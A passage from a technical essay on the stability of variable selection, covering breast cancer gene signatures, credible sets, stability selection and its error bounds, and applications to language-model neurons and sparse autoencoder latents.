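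*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability of Molecular Signatures* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) tested eight methods for selecting genes on four breast cancer datasets, all from the same type of chip. The task was to predict whether the cancer would return as metastases.

Four of the methods score each gene separately: the t-test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, the Bhattacharyya distance and relative entropy. The other four, which account for how genes work together, are the lasso, the elastic net, greedy forward selection (which adds one gene at a time) and recursive feature elimination (which repeatedly fits a support vector machine, or SVM, and drops the genes that contribute least). Haury and colleagues ran each method once on the full training data and in three "ensemble" versions that merged the rankings from many resampled datasets, for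 a total of 32 methods.

Each method selected 100 genes, and the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on them. The table shows the average AUROC of the single-run methods with two of the classifiers. Nearest centroids, the simplest of the five, assigns a patient to the class whose average expression profile is closer to the patient's own. For the last column, the researchers selected the genes on one dataset and trained and tested a nearest-centroid classifier on the others.

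| Selection method | Nearest centroids | Linear SVM | Genes from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genes | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| t-test | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Relative entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Recursive elimination | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Greedy forward selection | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Lasso | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
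| Elastic net | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

No method was significantly better than random genes in cross-validation with nearest centroids. The t-test had the highest average, but its lead was significant only over relative entropy and greedy forward selection. That lead disappeared with a linear SVM, where the t-test did no better than random genes and the lasso was 0.06 ahead. Random genes fell further behind when the lists were shorter, as expected from the averaging argument.

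Haury and colleagues measured stability as the share of genes that two lists have in common. In the mildest test, the lists came from overlapping subsets of one dataset. A harder test used two halves of a dataset with no patients in common, and a third used different datasets. Methods that score each gene separately were clearly more stable than the rest. Overall, they judged the t-test best on both accuracy and stability.

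The t-test gives similar scores to genes that are near copies of each other, so they tend to enter the list together, while the lasso tends to keep only one or two of them. The elastic net's lists were not significantly more stable than the lasso's, although it should have fixed this problem. Stability selection, one of the three ensemble versions, did not make the lasso significantly more stable either.

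The ensembles did little to improve accuracy either. The t-test's AUROC with nearest centroids went from 0.66 to 0.65 with all three ensemble versions. Resampling made recursive elimination more stable when the two lists came from overlapping sets of patients, but the gain seemed to vanish when the patients did not overlap. Resamples of a single dataset share many patients, so stability measured on them probably overstates how stable a list would be on new data.

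Di Camillo, Sanavia and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Size and Heterogeneity of Samples on Biomarker Discovery*, give a more favourable view of resampling. They simulated patients with 10,000 genes, in whom a disease disrupted up to six central genes and so affected 155 in total. Because the data were simulated, they could check which selected genes were correct. Different methods classified patients about equally well, but repeating the selection over 100 random splits helped produce more precise and more stable lists. Resampling can evidently help in some settings, but Haury and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it will.

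Stability alone is not evidence that the selected genes are relevant. Two selection methods, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, gave lists that were more stable but less accurate than random selection. Haury and colleagues found that both methods favoured genes with low expression and a few outliers, almost regardless of which patients relapsed. A gene got a very high score if its outliers happened to fall mostly in one class. The lists even seemed easy to interpret biologically, but the interpretation would probably have been wrong.

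The comparison also helps explain why the original signatures disagreed. Lists from two halves of one dataset overlapped about as little as lists from different datasets, so the disagreement came mainly from the small number of patients, and less from differences between hospitals or laboratory procedures.

### The same gap in 2026

In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) tested whether newer methods also show a gap between how well they predict and how stable their lists of important variables are. They used 1,936 variables from 705 breast cancer patients to predict who was alive at the last follow-up. For each of seven methods, they listed the 20 most important variables, removed the top one, and ran the method again. A method passed only if the other 19 kept exactly the same order.

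The lasso, linear regression, principal component analysis and two tree-based methods, random forests and XGBoost, all failed. Two methods passed. One ranks variables by their variance, without using the outcome, and the other ranks them by their rank correlation with survival. Oka and Takefuji acknowledge that these two could not have failed, because they score each variable without using the others.

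The pass mark also doesn't show how large the differences between methods are. After the removal, XGBoost kept only 4 of its other 19 variables, but the lasso kept 18. The removed variable was the copy number of the gene TNFRSF11B, and the only new variable on the lasso's list was the copy number of COL14A1. These genes are close together on chromosome 8, so a tumour that gains copies of one usually gains copies of the other. The lasso seems to have sensibly replaced the missing variable with its closest substitute.

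Accuracy is little help in choosing between the methods. It ranged from 87.7% to 88.6%, and predicting that every patient was alive would have been 86.7% accurate.

### Whether different lists describe the same biology

Defenders of the signatures argued that different genes could still represent the same biological processes. This would be a good defense if true, because two lists can share no genes and still both implicate the immune response, for example. Researchers who use penalties that select whole pathways also hope it is true.

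Drier and Domany tested this on the Amsterdam and Rotterdam signatures. They checked which processes were over-represented in each list, allowing for the large number of overlapping categories in the databases. The only process they could confirm in both was cell proliferation, which doctors knew was important long before microarrays existed. Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in individual genes in *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (2008). Of the 524 genes they associated with survival under a strict test, 71% were strongly coexpressed with proliferation.

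Drier and Domany also explain how earlier researchers found wider agreement. One paper listed five pathways as common to several signatures, but each of the five contained only one gene from the Amsterdam list. The smallest pathway contained 8 of the 11,342 genes on the chip, so 50 random genes would include at least one of them about 3.5% of the time. The paper instead used the probability of including more than one, about 0.05%. Because there were 552 pathways to test, an overlap with a 3.5% probability is unremarkable.

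Haury and colleagues similarly found that the overall pattern of stability was much the same when they compared the biological functions of the selected genes instead of the genes themselves.

### Useful predictions from an arbitrary list

The signatures were useful even though the gene lists were unstable. Once researchers fix a list, they can measure how well it predicts outcomes for new patients, even though another sample would have produced a different list. *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* (2008) tested three signatures on an independent series of untreated patients. The signatures predicted outcomes about equally well, and all added information to the standard clinical measures.

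*70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (Cardoso, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2016) reports a later clinical trial of the Amsterdam signature that enrolled 6,693 women. For the 1,550 women who had a high risk by clinical criteria but a low risk by the signature, the trial chose at random which of the two would determine whether they received chemotherapy. Among those who went without it, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years, about 1.5 percentage points fewer than among those who received it. Many women could reasonably accept that difference to avoid chemotherapy.

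The trial is strong evidence that the signature predicts outcomes, but it did not test whether these 70 genes matter more to the disease than the next 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues had already warned against reading a prognostic list as a list of drug targets. Genes with known roles in cancer, such as NRAS (rank 260) and the immune-signalling gene IL-6 (rank 502), fell far below the top 70.

Instability does harm prediction somewhat. Kim found that signatures from different samples of 300 patients agreed on 94.61% of predicted outcomes, even though they shared few genes. But Kim built them all by the same procedure. In *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures reveals the high predictive capacity...*, Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008) applied nine published signatures to seven datasets. The signatures performed very similarly on average, yet all nine agreed on only half of the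 patients. Agreement among all nine is a demanding standard, but a patient in the other half could get a different prognosis from a different test.

### Credible sets

A more honest report would list the alternative gene sets. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* (2013) does this informally. It presents a signature of 17 genes, notes that many other sets would work just as well, and uses clusters of similar genes to suggest substitutes for each one.

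Geneticists developed a formal version of this for fine-mapping, where the variables are genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) and the aim is to find which ones affect a trait. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they can be almost perfectly correlated. The data can often show that one variant in a group has an effect, but not which one.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression, with application to genetic fine mapping*, introduced a method called SuSiE, for "sum of single effects". It writes the coefficient vector as

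b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

where each part has exactly one nonzero entry. For each part, the method calculates the probability that each variable is the one with the effect. It fits the parts in turn, subtracting the expected contribution of the others, and repeats this until the answers settle. To form a 95% credible set for one part, it adds variables from the most to the least probable until their probabilities sum to at least 95%. The set should then contain a variable with a real effect at least 95% of the time, provided the model is right.

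Take the earlier case of neurons A and B, which correlate at 0.95. Only A has an effect, with a coefficient of 0.3, and there are 400 samples and noise with standard deviation 1. On average, A's log-likelihood exceeds B's by

400 × 0.3² × (1 − 0.95²) / 2 ≈ 1.76

so a typical dataset favours A by e^1.76, or nearly 6 to 1. If the two are equally likely beforehand, A gets a probability of 85% and B gets 15%, and the credible set is {A, B}.

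The lasso picks B first in about one dataset in six. The credible set contains both neurons in about three quarters of datasets, A alone in most of the rest, and B alone in fewer than one in a hundred. With 1,600 samples, the typical odds rise above 1,000 to 1 and the set shrinks to A. If B were an exact copy of A, the set would stay at {A, B} no matter how much data there was.

A large credible set whose members hardly correlate means only that SuSiE found no clear effect, and the method normally discards such sets. SuSiE also assumes that there are few effects, so it would suit the breast cancer data poorly if most of the 1,234 genes associated with survival each made a small contribution of its own.

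Another problem with applying credible sets to neurons is that each set rests on the assumption that a single member is responsible. That is often reasonable for genetic variants, but two neurons that are near-copies may both contribute to a network's output, and Yavuz found cases where either of two separate groups of neurons could change an answer. A credible set of neurons would then be a list of interchangeable predictors, and researchers would still have to intervene on its members, separately and together, to learn which ones the network uses.

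## Stability selection

Cancer researchers resampled their data to show that their gene lists were unstable. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, used resampling to choose variables. They ran the lasso on many random halves of a dataset and kept the variables it selected in most of them. Under certain assumptions, this guarantees a limit on the expected number of irrelevant variables kept, which the lasso alone does not do. Interpretability researchers now look for stable neurons in a similar way, but small changes to the procedure can remove the guarantee.

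### Half-samples and selection frequencies

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random half of the samples, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half over a chosen range of λ, and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest 100.
4. For each variable and each λ, calculate the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples on which the lasso selected the variable.
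5. Keep every variable whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π at some λ in the range.

Other selection methods can replace the lasso in step 2. When there are more variables than samples, the whole procedure takes about 25 times as long as one lasso fit to all the data, or about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The outcome was how fast each sample produced riboflavin (vitamin B2), and the variables were the activity levels of 4,088 genes. They left 6 genes unchanged, chosen at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the outcome, and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples so that those genes were certain to be irrelevant. They used the same shuffle for each of the 4,082, so these genes kept their correlations with one another but lost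 any real connection to riboflavin production.

With λ chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. A different λ would not have solved the problem, because only three of the six real genes stood out on the lasso path and the other three entered among many shuffled ones. Selection frequencies separated real genes from shuffled ones better, and the four genes selected most often were all real.

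The test was fairly easy in one respect, because shuffling also removed any real correlation between the 4,082 genes and the other six. The only correlations left between relevant and irrelevant variables were accidental. In most gene data, and in neural networks, there would be real ones too.

### The bound on false selections

Let V be the number of irrelevant variables that reach the threshold, and let q be the average number of variables that the lasso selects on a half-sample, counting a variable if it enters at any λ in the range. If π is above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

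E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where E(V) is the expected value of V and p is the number of candidate variables. With 4,088 genes and π = 0.9, an analyst who wants to expect no more than one false selection can stop each lasso path once 57 genes have entered. This doesn't require knowing how noisy the outcome is, whereas the right λ for an ordinary lasso depends on the noise.

The proof splits the data into two halves with no samples in common. Suppose the lasso has at most a q/p chance of selecting an irrelevant variable on one half. The halves are independent, so the chance that it selects the variable on both is at most (q/p)². Now suppose the variable's selection frequency is 0.9. The lasso misses it on each half in 10% of the possible splits, so it selects it on both halves in at least 80%, or 2π − 1, of the splits. This share averages at most (q/p)² over repeated datasets, so it can reach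 2π − 1 in at most a fraction (q/p)²/(2π − 1) of the datasets. Summing this over at most p irrelevant variables gives the bound.

Two assumptions guarantee that an irrelevant variable's chance of selection is at most q/p. The first, a mild one, is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing. The second is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) explain in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* that in practice these variables must all have the same chance of selection, so they should, for example, all correlate equally with the relevant variables.

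Zhao and Yu's three-variable example shows how badly the bound can fail without exchangeability. Their irrelevant variable X₃ enters the lasso path first and never leaves, so its selection frequency is about 100%. Suppose we add independent irrelevant variables until there are 10,000 variables in total, and stop each path at 10 variables. With π = 0.9, the formula bounds the expected number of false selections at 0.0125, but stability selection keeps X₃ every time.

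Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on simulated outcomes with real variables from the riboflavin genes and a yeast dataset. Stability selection found nearly as many relevant variables as a cross-validated lasso and far fewer irrelevant ones. They report that the number of false selections stayed close to their target of 2.5, although the formula gives 4 for the settings they describe. Exchangeability probably did not hold in either dataset, so the bound can hold under some violations of that assumption.

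The bound can also be too cautious. Werner (2022), in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, found that stability selection could select no variables on noisy data, because even the relevant ones were selected in too few half-samples. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, attribute the small selected sets to loose bounds. They integrate each variable's selection frequency over λ instead of taking its maximum. This makes the bounds orders of magnitude tighter, so an analyst can keep more variables for the same error limit.

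### Randomised penalties

Resampling alone does not remove the need for the irrepresentable condition, because the lasso selects a variable like X₃ on every half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore proposed the randomised lasso, which gives each variable its own penalty, redrawn for each fit from between λ and λ/α. The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the penalties vary more.

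We can work out the effect on Zhao and Yu's example, again with unlimited data and no noise. Take α = 0.2 and suppose each penalty is either λ or 5λ, with equal probability. The inner product of X₃ with the residual is now two thirds of the sum of the penalties on X₁ and X₂. X₃ stays out if this is below its own penalty:

- If X₃ has a penalty of λ, it always gets in, because the inner product is at least 4λ/3.
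- If X₃ has a penalty of 5λ, it stays out unless X₁ and X₂ both have penalties of 5λ too. With one penalty of λ and one of 5λ, for example, the inner product is 4λ.

X₃ therefore stays out of three eighths of the fits, and its selection frequency falls from 100% to 62.5%. When λ is small, X₁ and X₂ enter every time, so a threshold of 80% selects exactly the right variables. A single randomised fit would not be enough, because it might include X₃.

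In the riboflavin experiment, the randomised lasso with α = 0.2 ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also compared stability selection with the ordinary lasso, at its best λ, in 64 simulated scenarios. In nearly all of them, stability selection found at least as many relevant variables before its first mistake. The exception was scenarios with independent variables, where the two methods were about equal. Random penalties helped most when many variables violated the irrepresentable condition.

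They also prove that the randomised lasso can recover the support without that condition. The main requirement is that no moderately large group of columns is nearly linearly dependent. With high probability, the method then selects no irrelevant variables and finds every relevant variable whose coefficient is large enough. This holds for every λ above a certain minimum, so the only risk of choosing too large a λ is missing relevant variables.

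However, the theorem's constants are far from practical. With seven relevant variables, the fewest it covers, its assumptions require nearly 4,000 samples and an α below about 0.014. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend an α between 0.2 and 0.8, so the theorem supports the idea of random penalties but doesn't cover their normal use.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, note that the original bound strictly applies only when the analyst uses every possible half-sample, and the riboflavin data have about 3 × 10³³ of them. They instead pair each random half-sample with the half it leaves out. They prove a bound that holds for any number of pairs, even one, without assuming exchangeability or better-than-random selection.

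In exchange, they bound the expected number of variables with low selection probability that reach the threshold, instead of the expected number of irrelevant variables that do. A variable's selection probability is its chance of selection on a fresh dataset of half the size, and it counts as low if it is at or below the average over all variables, q/p. The upper bound is q²/((2π − 1)p), the same formula as before.

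X₃ has a selection probability near 1, so the new bound doesn't cover it. Hofner and colleagues argue that such a variable is hardly noise. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, because X₃ carries information about the outcome. It is less reassuring if the aim is to find the support, or to learn which neurons a network uses, because a neuron that merely correlates with several relevant ones could be selected every time.

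Shah and Samworth also derive tighter bounds by assuming that the distribution of selection frequencies has a fairly regular shape. They applied both kinds of bound to 62 samples of colon tissue with 1,908 genes, selecting 8 genes on each half-sample and allowing an expected 0.1 genes with low selection probability. With the original bound, they kept 0.5 genes on average, and the resulting classifier misclassified 28.4% of the test samples. With the tighter bound, they kept 2.3 genes, and the error fell to 17.3%. In their published simulations, the tighter bound held in every setting but one, where the average was 1.03 against a limit of 1.

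In the same simulations, stability selection with the best possible threshold did about as well as the lasso with the best possible λ. The main benefit of stability selection was that Shah and Samworth could set the threshold without knowing which variables were relevant. Finding the best λ requires that knowledge.

### How correlated variables split the votes

Stability selection can miss variables that are near copies of each other because it counts each variable's selections separately. If the lasso picks one of two copies at random on each half-sample, each is selected about 50% of the time, and both can fall below a 60% threshold even though the lasso selected one of them every time. With ten copies, each is selected about 10% of the time.

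The problem remains even when one neuron is better than its copies. In the earlier example of neuron A and its ten near copies, A enters the lasso path first about one time in six with 400 samples. On half-samples of 200, it enters first only about one time in twenty, so halving the data divides the vote even more.

Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that this can happen. In their model, the outcome depends on an unobserved variable Z and on a slightly less important variable X₃ (unrelated to Zhao and Yu's X₃). The analyst has X₃ and two equally good proxies for Z, each equal to Z plus a little noise. If the procedure keeps the first two variables on each lasso path, the selection frequency of X₃ approaches 1 as the sample grows, while that of each proxy approaches one half. Stability selection therefore ranks X₃ first, although either proxy alone would predict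 better. The proof covers only a narrow range of coefficients for Z, just above that of X₃. If Z were much more important, the lasso would select both proxies.

Their simulation, which is less delicate, had 200 samples and 100 variables: ten proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with Z, ten weaker relevant variables, and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker variables were selected more often than any proxy, and stability selection predicted worse than the lasso for most model sizes. Its selected sets were still the most stable at most sizes, because it consistently left out the ten proxies, which were the best predictors.

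Faletto and Bien's remedy is to compute selection frequencies for clusters of correlated variables. A cluster counts as selected whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members, so the two proxies together would have a frequency near 1. The analyst can then represent each chosen cluster by its most frequently selected member, the plain average of its members, or an average weighted by their selection frequencies. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, with clusters in place of variables. Faletto and Bien tried the method on 1,058 lines of a small flowering plant, predicting flowering time from 1,000 genetic variants clustered by correlation. The weighted average gave the best predictions.

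For neurons, a high cluster frequency would support the claim that some member of a group predicts the label, much as a credible set would. But according to *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025), the measured stability can be misleading if the clusters are wrong or the variables are related in ways more complicated than pairwise correlation. The paper proposes comparing the subspaces that the selected variables span, so that replacing a variable with a near copy hardly counts as a change. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses the opposite error, selecting an irrelevant variable because it correlates with relevant ones. Its method adds random noise to the variables before each fit and uses complementary pairs to control errors.

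### Citation-error neurons

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) looked for neurons that predict mistakes in the references a language model writes from memory. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on 50 computer science topics and checked five fields in each: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). They measured each feedforward neuron's contribution to its layer, as in the H-Neuron study, and used the contributions of all 1,769,472 neurons to predict whether a field was wrong.

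For each field, they fitted a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty to each of 20 half-samples and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits. They then dropped neurons with negative coefficients. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

Chen and colleagues cite Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound and say it is well below one. With π = 0.6, the bound is q²/353,894, so it is below one only if the average fit selects fewer than 595 neurons. They do not report q. We can calculate a minimum for titles, because each of the 224 neurons appeared in at least 13 of the 20 fits, so q is at least 146 and the bound is at least 0.06. The real q also includes neurons with negative coefficients and neurons that fell short of the threshold, and there could be many of those. The claim may be true, but a reader cannot check it. Chen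 and colleagues could have estimated q by adding up the selection frequencies of all the neurons, as Shah and Samworth suggest.

Even if q were low, the bound might not hold, because its assumptions are doubtful. Chen and colleagues say the neurons are highly correlated, so the irrelevant ones are unlikely to be exchangeable. The large number of candidates also makes the bound look better than it should. If only a tenth of the neurons ever have a realistic chance of selection, the other 1.6 million increase p without preventing any errors, and the limit on q should be 188, not 595.

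The samples may not be independent either. Chen and colleagues requested references on the same topics in eight citation styles, so the model may have cited the same paper repeatedly, and near-identical references could then end up in both halves of a split. They kept topics separate between the training and test data but do not mention doing this for the half-samples. Twenty half-samples are also rather few, since a neuron that would be selected 50% of the time over many half-samples has about a 13% chance of passing.

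As a check, Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, and no neuron passed the threshold. This is good evidence that the selected neurons reflect a real signal. But shuffling removes every association with the label, so the check cannot detect a neuron that passes only because it correlates with a relevant one.

They then changed the neurons' activations while the model wrote new references. The table shows the percentage of references with the targeted field correct.

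| Field | No intervention | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues consider amplification the clearest evidence of a causal link, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific increase in invented titles.

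Zeroing the selected neurons is a better test because it has a random control. It improved titles and authors by about six points each, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. Zeroing the selected neurons did better than zeroing random ones on four of the five fields, with a p-value of 0.062.

Much of that advantage arises because zeroing random neurons does surprisingly large damage. It lowered title accuracy by 16 points, although even 224 neurons are only about one in 8,000. Without an explanation for this drop, it is hard to know what the comparison with random neurons measures.

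The neurons also do not appear to be specific to their fields. Zeroing the year neurons slightly lowered year accuracy but raised author accuracy by 5.7 points, almost as much as zeroing the author neurons did. Zeroing the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6 points. So the intervention may reduce some citation errors, but the evidence that each group controls its own field is weak.

### BERT neurons that detect AI-written text

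In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human text. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of each of BERT's 12 layers (9,216 in total), taken at the position that summarises the whole text, rather than feedforward units. For each of six text generators, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by people.

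They fitted an L1 logistic regression 15 times for each generator, using five-fold cross-validation with three random divisions of the texts. A neuron counted as stable if at least 80% of the fits selected it. For GPT-4, the average fit selected 74 neurons, and 60 neurons were stable.

Blicharz and Grunwald do not claim an error bound, but their rule is so similar to stability selection that a reader might be tempted to apply the stability selection bound. With π = 0.8, q = 74 and p = 9,216, that bound is 1.0 expected false selections among the 60 stable neurons. For the other generators, it is between 0.6 and 1.3.

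These figures are not valid, because each fit used 80% of the texts instead of half. Two fits from the same division share 75% of their training texts, and two from different divisions share about 80%. The proof of the bound relies on pairs of halves with no samples in common, so that a chance association in one half is unlikely to recur in the other. Here, a chance association in the shared texts tends to recur across fits. Hofner and colleagues stress that subsamples must be half the data and that any other size would require a different bound.

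The overlap also inflates the Jaccard similarity between fits, which averaged 0.67 to 0.76. Blicharz and Grunwald compare this with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets of neurons and conclude that the selection is 150 to 230 times more stable than chance. But overlap alone would produce some agreement. If the neurons were independent and carried no signal, and each fit kept the 74 most correlated with the labels, two fits that shared 79% of their texts would have a similarity of about 0.18. The observed values are about four times as high, so much of the stability is real, but the comparison with random sets greatly exaggerates it.

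They also chose the penalty strength and the number of texts to make the selection stable. Among settings that selected at least 50 neurons, they took the one with the highest similarity for the least stable generator. This is a sensible way to find a stable set, but the resulting similarity is weaker evidence of stability because they chose the settings to maximize it.

A separate test avoids some of these problems. Blicharz and Grunwald grouped 11 generators into five families, selected neurons using four families, and tested a probe on text from the fifth. The probe was 76.3% to 93.7% accurate with the 91 to 125 selected neurons, and 88.6% to 99.7% accurate with all 9,216. The selected neurons therefore help to detect text from new generators.

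The interventions provide less evidence about control. In one, Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' activations on a human text with their values from an AI-written text on similar material. This changed the classification from human to AI for 1.1% to 8.2% of texts, depending on the generator. Replacing random sets of the same size did so 10 to 16 times less often. But the classification came from a second linear probe that took all 9,216 neurons as input, and BERT did not process the text again after the change, so the experiment altered only the probe's inputs. As with the H-Neurons, a probe had already selected these neurons for their ability to predict the label, so it is unsurprising that they changed the classification more often than random ones.

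Replacing the selected neurons with their average values lowered the second probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald accept that many other neurons carry the same signal and call the selected set one sufficient subspace among others. When they ranked neurons by how well each one predicts the label on its own, the resulting sets had a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.19 with the L1 sets.

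They could obtain a valid bound by refitting on complementary halves of 3,750 texts, keeping each AI-written text in the same half as the human passage it was based on. In their trial runs with 3,500 texts, the same penalty selected 38 to 51 neurons per fit. At π = 0.8, Shah and Samworth's formula would then limit the expected number of stable neurons with low selection probability to about 0.3 to 0.5. The similarity between those trial fits was 0.53 to 0.68, so fewer neurons might pass the threshold.

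## Which sparse autoencoder units reappear across training runs

Stability selection can count how often the lasso selects a variable because every half-sample has the same variables. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents during training, and two runs can learn the same directions in a different order, so latent 500 in one run may not match latent 500 in another. Researchers must therefore decide when latents from different runs count as the same before they can measure how often a latent reappears.

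### Matching latents between runs

Most studies compare latents' directions by cosine similarity. One-to-one matching pairs each latent in one run with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing that maximizes average similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent to the most similar one in the other run, so several latents can have the same match. If one run has two near copies of a direction and the other has only one, nearest-neighbour matching finds a good match for both copies, but one-to-one matching finds a good match for only one.

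In practice, the choice of matching method hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matched latents with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.978.

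The threshold matters more. Both studies require a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. That is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, but it is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.14. In every design Gerasimov and colleagues tested, fewer latents reappeared reliably when they raised the threshold, though the ranking of the designs stayed the same.

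Latents with similar directions in two training runs do not always activate on the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched directions. But the sets of latents active on a given input had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.40. With 40 active latents per input, about 23 of the 40 in one run had their counterparts active in the other.

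### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

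Even after seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well where it would activate. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same latent.

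Agreement fell as the number of latents grew and as more of them were active at once, but rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Another encouraging result, on matching latents between layers of Gemma 2, probably depended on its use of public autoencoders, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had all started from the same random seed.

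### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's direction.

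This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75. Some 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% lay in between. (Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appear to be the same settings.) The design of the autoencoder made a large difference:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
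|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The L1 autoencoders were the most stable, but they needed about three times as many active latents as TopK to reconstruct the activations almost as well. Stability also varied between models and layers. With TopK, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M.

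Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents were more often about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable latents more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

To see how much the unstable latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random sets of them. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one in the comparison, which more than offset the difference in how often the two kinds are active. Removing unstable latents barely lowered the explained variance and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

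So most of what the autoencoder contributes on ordinary text comes from latents that would also appear in other runs. But average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of how much rare features matter. A latent active on one token in 10,000 can hardly change that average, even if it is essential on that token.

### The same plane with different axes

If a latent does not reappear, the other run may have missed that part of the activation space or covered it with different directions. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the same plane. The vector (1, 1) has activations of 1 and 1 in the first run and 1.4 and 0.2 in the second, and both codes reconstruct it exactly with two active latents. Both also do this for any vector with positive coordinates whose second coordinate is at least as large as its first.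 If the data contain only such vectors, they determine the plane but not its axes.

The axes become identifiable if the features sometimes occur alone. Representing the vector (0, 2) takes one latent from the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), but two from the other pair, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6. A limit on the number of active latents would then favour the first pair.

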